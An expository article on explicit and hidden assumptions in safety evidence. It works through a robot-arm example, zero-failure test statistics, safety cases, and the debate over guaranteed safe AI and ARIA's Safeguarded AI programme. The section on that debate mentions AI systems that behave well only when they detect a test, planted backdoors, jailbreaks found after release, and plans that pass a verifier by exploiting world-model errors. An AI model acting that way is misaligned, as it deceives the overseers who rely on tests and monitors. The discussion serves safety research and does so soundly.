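# Explicit and hidden assumptions in evidence of safety

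## What a guarantee and a test record each assume

Engineers, companies and regulators use safety evidence to decide whether a system, such as an aircraft control, a nuclear reactor, a self-driving car or an artificial intelligence (AI) model, is safe enough to use. This evidence comes mainly in two forms. A *model-based guarantee* is a proof or probability bound that holds if a stated model of the system and its surroundings is correct. A *tail estimate* uses tests or operating data to estimate how often rare and severe failures occur. "Tail" refers to the thin end of a probability distribution, where rare events lie.

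A guarantee and a test record both depend on conditions that may be false. Such a condition is an *explicit assumption* if the authors wrote it down and a *hidden assumption* if nobody did.

People who favour guarantees argue that written assumptions make better evidence because a reader can find, question and test them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, argues that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world. It says that a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, "simply makes these assumptions explicit". Critics reply that a written list can give false confidence, because readers may assume it is complete, and because a tiny failure probability at the end of a proof can distract them from the much larger chance that one of the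 assumptions is false.

### A robot arm that must not strike anyone

A robot arm that shares a factory floor with people is simple enough to show both kinds of evidence. Its *safety specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, is that the moving arm never touches a person. One common method is speed and separation monitoring, which the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 describes: a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the arm so that it can always come to rest before contact. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the smallest safe distance as a sum, which in simplified notation is

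S = H + R + B + C + U

H is the distance the person covers while the arm reacts and brakes. R is the distance the arm covers before its brakes act, and B is its braking distance. C is an allowance for how far a person can reach, and U covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

As an invented example, suppose nobody walks towards the arm faster than 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds and the brakes stop the arm in a further 0.4 seconds. In that half second the person covers up to 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3 metres. Adding 0.2 metres for reach and measurement error gives a safe distance of 1.3 metres. This calculation proves that the arm stops before the person reaches it, provided all the inputs are right. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, they cover 1.5 metres in the half second and meet the arm while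 it is still moving. The arithmetic is still correct, but the guarantee no longer holds because it depends on nobody exceeding 1.6 metres per second.

Real scanners and brakes also break down sometimes, so a careful guarantee gives a probability. It has the form "if A holds, the probability of failure is at most d", where A stands for all the assumptions together and "failure" means that the arm strikes someone on a given approach.

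The engineers could also skip the model and collect a test record. They have people walk up to the arm 3,000 times, and it strikes nobody.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Let p be the unknown probability of a strike on one approach. If the approaches are independent, the chance of n approaches without a strike is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record with no strikes would have a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 0.001 for 3,000 approaches.

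Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients with no complications. Higher confidence requires more trials. At 99%, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, asks for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of 0.001, and 46,000 to support 0.0001. Targets such as one failure in a billion flight hours would require far more testing than is feasible.

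The formula contains only n, and nothing in it shows what kind of trials they were. It holds on four conditions.

The trials must be independent. This is hard to ensure for software because, as Littlewood notes, a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Likewise, if it succeeds on an input once, it will succeed on every identical repeat. If the 3,000 approaches were 30 different approaches, each repeated identically 100 times, the repeats may have added almost no evidence. The useful n is then nearer 30, and the bound is close to 10%.

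The trials must also have *coverage*, meaning that they include the situations met in real use, in their real proportions. Suppose every test subject walked up from the front, but in the working factory one approach in twenty comes from behind, where the scanner is blind. The true rate of strikes could then be as high as 5%, even though the tests recorded none. Littlewood points out more generally that a product's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another.

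Even a record with perfect coverage describes only the past. Using it to predict requires assuming *stationarity*, meaning that the system and its surroundings stay as they were when the data were collected. A software update violates this assumption, and so do workers who get used to the arm and pass closer to it each month.

Finally, someone has to recognise a failure when it happens. If observers notice only half of all contacts, the 3/n bound applies only to noticed contacts, and the bound on all contacts is twice as high, 0.002 instead of 0.001. Medical reviewers face the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that before they conclude anything from a count of zero, they ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the patients were followed.

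To say how likely p is to lie below 0.001, an analyst has to make a further assumption, called a *prior*, about what values of p seemed plausible before the tests. The 95% bound does not, strictly, mean that this likelihood is 95%, and it is not the probability that the next approach will end in a strike. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the answer depends on the prior. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. With priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral, the limit that the analyst is 95% sure the risk lies below ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. With a prior based on the known risk of the older agent, it is 0.11%.

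Winkler and colleagues also warn against assuming that it is cautious to use the upper bound in later calculations, because overestimating one error rate can lead to underestimating a danger. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the false alarm rate was set at the upper bound of 3/13,000, but 5.3% if the rate was based on everything the family and the medical experts knew about the test.

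### Putting a number on doubt

A guarantee gives the risk on the condition that its assumptions are true. *Assumption doubt* is the probability that they are false. Write x for that probability and q for the probability of failure when they are false. Then

total risk ≤ (1 − x)d + xq

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies ordinary probability theory to scientific reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. It points out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound.

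Suppose a guarantee for the robot arm puts d at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that its assumptions are false. If nothing is known about how the arm would behave in that case, the safe choice is to set q = 1, which treats a strike as certain. The total probability of a strike is then about 1%, ten million times the figure in the guarantee. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumptions are false, so a better proof that lowered d to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

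*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the conservative form of the formula, with q = 1, for software. An expert who believes, with doubt x, that the failure probability is below y should put the probability of failure on the next demand at no more than x + y − xy. Here x includes doubt about the claim from any source, so the formula applies to a test record as well as a proof. If an engineer takes the 3,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, x is 5% and the bound is about 5.1%. That 5% includes only the doubt due to the limited number of trials. A further 1% doubt about coverage, or about any of the other conditions, raises the bound to about 6%.

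| Evidence | Bound if the claim is true | Doubt | Failure probability if it is false | Total risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | one in a billion | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Guarantee with a stronger proof | one in a trillion | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Guarantee with better-checked assumptions | one in a billion | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Guarantee with a milder failure | one in a billion | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01% |
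| 3,000 clean trials | 0.001 | 5% | 1 | 5.1% |
| 3,000 clean trials, with doubt about the conditions | 0.001 | 5.95% | 1 | 6% |

These totals are upper limits, and q = 1 is usually far too pessimistic, since an arm that struck everyone who came near it would soon be taken out of service. Bishop and colleagues show that an expert who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.0005 can claim a failure probability of no better than 0.0105 before seeing the system run. After 50 failure-free demands, the figure falls to 0.00057. Those 50 runs rule out q = 1, and the most damaging value still compatible with them is about 2%. For the arm, if the conditions hold and every value of p seemed equally likely at the start, the 3,000 trials bring the probability of a strike on the next approach down from 5.1% to about 0.03%.

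However, Bishop and colleagues count a run as failure-free evidence only if it is representative of real use and failure detection is perfect. Clean runs do not resolve doubts about those conditions. For example, a thousand runs in which a person safely approaches from the front do not show what happens when someone approaches from behind.

Choosing x is even harder, since nobody has a table of how often safety arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues offer some rough anchors. They cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and they treat that as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. For arithmetic errors, they look at hospitals, where 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose even though a patient's life may depend on it. They also distinguish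 errors in the background theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. These anchors don't determine x for a particular robot arm, but they suggest that anyone who puts x at one in a million ought to have an unusually good reason. If x is much higher than that, how far a guarantee of one in a billion can be trusted depends mostly on x.

### From writing an assumption down to acting on it

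Writing an assumption down improves safety only if it leads someone to correct x, lower x or lower q, because writing it down does not in itself change any quantity in the formula.

Correcting x means discovering that the doubt was larger than people thought. For example, a shift supervisor might read "nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second" and point out that half the floor runs for the bus at five o'clock. The physical risk hasn't changed, but the company now knows that it should not start the arm. Lowering x means making the assumption true more often, for instance with a gate that people cannot run through. Lowering q means limiting the damage when the assumption fails. One way to do this is power and force limiting, which ISO/TS 15066 allows and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications (2025)* describes. The arm may touch a person while moving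 if the energy it transfers stays below a threshold for that part of the body. If an arm obeys this limit as well as the distance rule, a runner may get a bump instead of a broken rib. The method's inputs, such as the effective mass of the body part, can also be wrong.

Between the page and the factory floor an assumption can pass through four stages, and it can stop at any of them.

- **Written down.** The speed limit of 1.6 metres per second appears in the design document.
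- **Checkable.** Someone could find out whether it is true. Walking speed is easy to measure. "Workers will behave sensibly" is also a written assumption, but it gives an inspector nothing to measure.
- **Actually checked.** Someone timed people on this floor, at the hours when they hurry.
- **Monitored in use.** A *runtime monitor*, a device or program that checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold, measures each person's speed and stops the arm when the speed is too high.

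A check can correct x on the day someone makes it. Only monitoring deals with later changes, so it is the main protection against a loss of stationarity, but industrial practice tends to leave it out. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration (2021)* reports that factories using speed and separation monitoring typically do not measure how fast people move. They divide the floor into a green zone, where the robot arm runs at full speed, a yellow zone, where it slows, and a red zone, where it stops. The rules for sizing the zones take account of human speed, so the assumption about speed is explicit and easy to check, but nothing in such a layout would detect during operation that it had become false.

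The assumptions behind a test record can be stated as explicitly as those in a mathematical proof. A statistician can write down that the test approaches matched the real ones in speed and direction, that nobody has changed the scanner's software since March, and that two people reviewed the video for contacts. Bishop and colleagues similarly list the conditions behind a failure-free test.

Formal methods also leave some assumptions unstated. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a design or program meets its specification. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from a stated premise, so every assumption the proof uses within the model must be explicit, which is an advantage over an ordinary test report. But assumptions about anything the model omits remain unstated. For example, the distance rule for the arm has no term for a part that slips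 out of the gripper and flies across the room, so a proof based on the rule would succeed whether or not that could happen. Littlewood adds that the proof may contain an error, and that the specification may fail to capture what the engineers wanted. In his view, a faulty proof would also leave the true failure rate unknown. Such a proof therefore does not help to estimate q in the formula.

### Safety cases and defeaters

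In many industries, the people responsible for a system must write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to aviation, cars and healthcare, and developers of advanced AI have begun to adopt it. The argument starts from a top claim, such as "the arm will not injure anyone in this factory", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a test result, a proof or some other record. A safety case can use a guarantee and a test record as separate *argument legs* for the same claim.

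A *defeater* is a specific reason why a step in a safety case might fail. "The scanner sits at waist height and cannot detect a kneeling worker" is a defeater for the claim that the scanner detects everyone. The people making the case can answer it with evidence, change the design, or leave it standing as a known weakness. A reviewer who looks for defeaters is in effect looking for hidden assumptions. In this example, the claim about the scanner depended on the unstated assumption that people stay upright.

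A safety case works only if people use it to look for problems. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise and confirm what their writers had already decided. They also stress that a safety case should accompany a system from early design until its retirement. Even if engineers list every assumption just before the system goes into service, one of them may later stop being true, and a document that is never updated will not show the change.

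If the arm does strike someone, an investigator who wants to know what the evidence was worth must find out which assumptions were explicit, which were hidden, which failed, and whether writing down the failed one would have exposed it. The last question is the hardest, and its answer varies from case to case. If the worker was kneeling, a line in the safety case saying "everyone in the area is standing" might well have made a reviewer doubt it and check. If the worker was running, the safety case already stated the assumption that failed.

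## Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics, 2024 to 2026

The distance rule for the robot arm is a guarantee for a machine that does one simple job in a small space. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same kind of guarantee for AI systems that can plan, write software and control machinery. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*. The verifier checks whether the AI system's output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

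Suppose the operator of a power grid asks an AI system for tomorrow's schedule. The system can propose a schedule but cannot send commands to the grid. The verifier uses the world model to compute the consequences, and the schedule takes effect only if the verifier can show that no line will overload. Researchers call this kind of checkpoint a *gatekeeper*. Its practical advantage is that nobody needs to understand how the AI system arrived at the schedule.

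The definition also requires the world model to cover all of the AI system's future effects that are relevant to the specification. Most of the criticism concerns this requirement.

### The scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they could be built. A model's level in this ranking also affects who could read its assumptions.

| Level | World model | Who could read its assumptions |
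|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; beliefs about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nobody |
| 1 | A trained simulator with unreadable inner workings | Nobody, although people can test its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | People can check whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which human experts have fully audited | Experts in the field |
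| 4 | Models with a proof that they are faithful simplifications of physical law | Anyone who can follow the physics and the proof's premises |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | There are no assumptions about the world to read |

On this scale, the paper's claim that a world model makes assumptions explicit is clearly true only from level 3 upwards. A trained simulator at level 1 contains many assumptions about how the world behaves, but they are stored as numbers in a neural network and not written in a form that a reviewer could question.

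Engineers have written adequate models by hand for machines whose surroundings they know well, such as aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues think machine learning may have to supply the model, and they concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate. They propose using a model that allows a range of behaviour instead of predicting one course, and a verifier that checks the whole range.

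The paper has similar scales for the other two parts. Specifications range from none at all to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proof short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels provide strong guarantees, and the weakest of those three is a test method with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

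### The case against relying on tests alone

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real failures, but deny that tests alone can justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a secret input triggers, and use cryptographic methods to make it extremely hard to find without that input.

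Their other arguments concern coverage and stationarity. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its developer might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Using powerful AI will itself create new situations, so the paper recommends assuming that conditions will change. An AI system might also behave well only when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

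The paper also draws on the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is suggestive, but materials and inspection also changed.

The paper acknowledges that tests can support stronger claims when engineers know something about a system's structure. Suppose a car has two sensors and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only one pedestrian in a million. If fog blinds both at once, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. A test engineer can state the assumption of independence as explicitly as any premise in a proof.

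### How a guarantee weakens over time

A footnote in the paper shows how doubt about the world model affects a proof. Suppose an AI system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the natural logarithm of this expression is 10,000 × ln(0.9999), or about −1, so the guaranteed probability is about 37%. A controller that makes one decision per second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours.

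| Chance of model error per step | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.0045% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 99% |

In the assumption-doubt formula, x is 63% for the third row. The true probability of safety may be much higher than 37%, because the footnote counts every error in the model as a violation, which sets q = 1, even though many errors would do no harm.

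The calculation holds only if e is an upper limit on the chance of error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*, a condition the footnote doesn't state. If the model is certain to be wrong at exactly one of the 10,000 steps, and each step is equally likely to be the one, the chance of error at any particular step is 0.0001, but the chance of no error at all is zero. If the model is instead either right throughout or wrong throughout, with a 0.0001 chance of the latter, the chance of error at each step is the same, but the chance of no error at all is 99.99%. Readers can therefore conclude little from a single figure for e unless they also know how errors at different steps are related. This matters because a model that omits a whole mechanism, as the distance rule for the arm omits dropped parts, has that flaw from the first step.

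It is also unclear how engineers would obtain e. If they estimate it from data, they can use the 3/n formula. Showing with 95% confidence that e is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 predictions without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Those predictions must meet the same four conditions as the robot arm's trials, including coverage and stationarity. The guarantee then depends on a tail estimate of the world model's errors.

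Using a world model still helps, because engineers can test it against recorded data without putting anyone at risk, and the results can support every AI system that uses the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure used in a specification may normally track harm but stop doing so once an AI system optimises against it. The same reasoning applies to world models. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find plans that pass only because the world model is wrong about them. Errors measured in ordinary operation would then understate the error rate for the plans the system actually chooses.

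Physics can supply some of the model without this kind of estimate, because its laws are extremely reliable in everyday conditions. But the paper notes that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. That depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the safety problem without solving it. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as part of a wider set of methods but objects to what its advocates claim for it.

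One of the talk's arguments is that large neural networks have far too many parameters for existing verification tools. This is a weak objection to a gatekeeper, which checks the network's proposals rather than its parameters. The argument about the world model is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that researchers do *threat modelling* directly, by listing the harms that concern them and asking why each would or would not happen.

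Hatfield-Dodds and Dalrymple agree on writing assumptions down, since a list of threats is also a set of explicit assumptions. They disagree about whether adding a proof is worth the effort. A better proof lowers d, the risk if all the assumptions hold, while threat modelling can correct x or suggest ways to reduce q. A lower d barely changes the total risk unless x is tiny, which favours threat modelling wherever the world model is doubtful. For a small program running on well-understood hardware, x may be low enough for the proof to matter. The proof covers every possible input, including ones nobody would have thought to list.

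Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

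Dickson adds that the harms people fear most from AI are the hardest to model. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that building AI systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence. One of their proposals concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson thinks that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers at the frontier of the field simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

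Even a perfect simulator would need accurate starting data. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Persuasion is harder still, because its effect depends on who receives a message and what they do with it. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so even specifying what counts as misinformation is difficult.

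The DNA objection applies to some versions of the proposal much more than others. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify whether the risk from any DNA sequence stays below a set limit, which would need the kind of biological model that Dickson thinks impossible. They also describe a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro has since explained that this machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then show that the machine makes no other sequences. The safety of the listed sequences would remain an explicit assumption, which biologists could check by ordinary means.

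Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine is the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no secret changes. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware can help, but *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, still lists this among the open problems.

### Models that are vague but not wrong

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Her main reply to the critics is that a world model doesn't have to be exact and can instead be a *sound over-approximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. For example, a model might specify only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is imprecise, but a proof can rely on it as long as it is true.

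A more cautious model would make the robot arm less useful. The safe distance of 1.3 metres assumed that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. A more cautious model could allow any speed up to 12.5 metres per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A person moving that fast would cover 6.25 metres in the half second that the arm needs to stop, so the safe distance would rise to 6.75 metres. The assumption about speed would be almost impossible to violate, but the arm would hardly ever move on a busy factory floor.

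In complicated calculations, over-approximation can accumulate until the result is useless. Suppose a verifier is given only that x lies between 0 and 1 and must compute the range of x − x. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track the relation, but doing so throughout a large system can take an enormous amount of computation. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build over-approximations of important real-world settings that are both sound and tight enough to prove anything useful.

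Ammann also argues that a good model can leave out most of the detail. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the developers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot won some of its matches against people. As she acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the simplification's error. The evidence that it was good enough came from playing, so the example shows that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

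Her reply on biology is more ambitious. She says scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. They could check whether any of its proteins might help it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence for which the answer is yes. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, since over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases. The method would still need a predictor of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous one. It would also assume that entry into human cells is the only route to harm, but Dickson had already pointed out that people can insert DNA into cells directly.

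Ammann herself considers the approach best suited to fields with solid scientific knowledge and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to show that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that they are urgently needed. Ammann's limits answer the part of this complaint about feasibility, but not the part about urgency.

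### What monitors and short horizons add

In case the world model is wrong, Ammann would rely on a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a safer mode when they diverge. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system, with a more cautious controller as backup. Before each move, a checker predicts a short way ahead whether the advanced controller is about to put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it. If so, the backup takes over. Engineers then have to verify only that the system stays recoverable over the next few steps.

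Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Under the assumption-doubt formula, that would be true if x were zero, because the total risk would be d and a monitor could not improve anything that mattered. But no guarantee about the physical world has x = 0. For the robot arm's guarantee, with x at 1% and q at 1, the total risk was at most about 1%. A monitor that prevents harm in 90% of the cases where the model is wrong lowers q to 0.1 and the total to about 0.1%.

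So monitoring and proof are compatible, but in this example the safety figure depends on the monitor and on x, and hardly on the proof. Hatfield-Dodds therefore has a fair point about the word "guarantee". The 90% figure also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one model failure in ten, engineers would have to see it catch about 30 independent failures in a row, of the kinds that occur in practice. As with other tail estimates, the test cases may not cover those kinds. A monitor may also share the world model's blind spots. If the scanner on the robot arm cannot detect a kneeling worker, a monitor that uses the same scanner will report that everything is normal.

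Another of Ammann's safeguards, also recommended in the 2024 paper, is a shorter time horizon. An AI system could run for a limited period and then stop unless the verifier approves it again. With e = 0.0001, a guarantee holds with 99% probability over 100 steps, compared with 37% over 10,000. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the probability that it holds throughout is again about 37%. Renewal reduces the overall risk only if something changes between periods, such as engineers correcting the model with new data or deciding not to continue.

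Ammann argues that most ways of making AI safe involve some description of what people want, and that a formal specification at least lets regulators, competitors and the public read the same text and object to it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state the assumptions behind a risk figure and a regulator can challenge them. A formal specification has this advantage over a description hidden in training data only if it is short and clear enough for outsiders to understand.

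### Ensuring safety and estimating it

Dalrymple and colleagues give a broader answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They write that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure this.

The argument depends on what "ensure" and "world model" mean. A clinical trial with 3,000 patients and no severe reactions can support the claim that a drug harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, even if nobody knows how the drug works. This estimate depends on assumptions, such as that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but it doesn't require a mathematical model of the body. If a world model is a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes, people can therefore have good evidence of safety without one.

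A defender could answer that "future patients will resemble those in the trial" is a simple world model. If any belief about the world counts as a world model, the argument is true, but it no longer favours formal models over trials, since both include such beliefs.

The argument works for very demanding safety targets. Nobody can run enough tests to show a failure rate of one in a billion, and test results mean little if an AI system behaves differently when it detects a test. If there is no good model either, nobody can show that the system is safe, but that doesn't mean a good model must be possible. A developer could also decide not to use the system, or give it so little power that a failure would do limited damage.

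The paper adds that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible once such systems exist. But the system's knowledge may be in a form that no human can read, which would put it at level 1 on the paper's scale. Carrying out a plan also takes less knowledge than guaranteeing safety, because it requires accurate predictions only for the course of action the plan follows, while a guarantee must cover every course the system might take.

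### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The programme also planned to pay for a specialised AI system that could build world models and proofs.

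ARIA dropped that plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills without special funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to a broader set of open-source tools for modelling and proof. It later also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that ARIA had hoped to show a safer way of deploying high-risk AI, but rapid progress had disproved the idea that such AI might not become openly available.

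Ammann also gives a political reason in the thesis she published in May 2026. The original aim was an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, and she now considers a timely agreement less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. None of these reasons is a concession to Hatfield-Dodds or Dickson, but the claim the programme aims to prove has changed from "this AI system will do no harm" to something closer to "this piece of software does what its specification says".

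Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which messages may pass between networks. It would protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks, many of which used to run over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. A firewall is much easier to model than a virus or a voter, because it receives strings of bits and either passes them on or blocks them, and because people designed both the program and the computer it runs on.

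ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explicitly limits its scope to what attackers can do by sending bits through wires. It excludes attacks that trick people, exploit wrongly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical effects such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. By that estimate, the other 60 to 70% comes from attacks that these proofs could not prevent.

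One of ARIA's suggested targets is software that decides which devices may connect to each other through WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can learn about and reach one another. It would rest on the assumptions that WireGuard's encryption works and that the office issuing digital identities does so correctly. If an attacker persuaded that office to register a false employee, the proof would remain valid but the attacker would get in. However, the assumption about identities is written down, so a security team knows which office to check and can inspect its procedures. The team would have no comparable way to check that a model of human psychology has left nothing out.

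ARIA also warns applicants that a specification may be incomplete, that a list of threats may omit real attacks and that trusted components may fail in use. It therefore plans to pay an independent team to attack the verified software. In each eight-week cycle, developers spend six weeks building and verifying the software, the attackers have one week to break it, and the last week is for review. A week without a successful attack is a short test, and it covers only the attacks the team thinks of. But the attackers have an advantage over ordinary testers, because they can read the specification and the stated assumptions beforehand and target the weakest ones.

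The work needed to write proofs has been the main practical obstacle even in software. According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI is reducing this work. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI models given a formal specification could produce code with a valid proof in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A small, trusted program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. These success rates don't measure whether the specification described the right behaviour. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit.

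By November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, and the programme page lists no results from them yet. Among the earlier projects on physical systems, one team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team had done this groundwork for a guarantee but had not yet built the system itself.

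A bet provides a smaller test of the physical side of the idea. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the 2024 paper's co-authors that by the end of 2026 nobody would have both produced a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and built at least three copies. If someone did, experts would have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. The discussion of terms soon turned to whether "picking" would include using a purpose-built device that opens the lock in a way no locksmith has thought of. The two sides agreed to leave disputes to an arbiter.

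## Flight software: what failure-free testing can show

The case for model-based guarantees is strongest where nobody could run enough tests, and aircraft software is the standard example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures of critical systems on airliners to be "extremely improbable". *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that the FAA uses this phrase for a failure that nobody expects during the lifetime of an aircraft model's whole fleet. In practice, engineers take it to mean at most one failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a system that just meets this target has about a 6% chance of failing at all in the life of the fleet.

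### How long the tests would take

By the 3/n bound, it takes 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. One machine running continuously would need about 340,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each carrying passengers for 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

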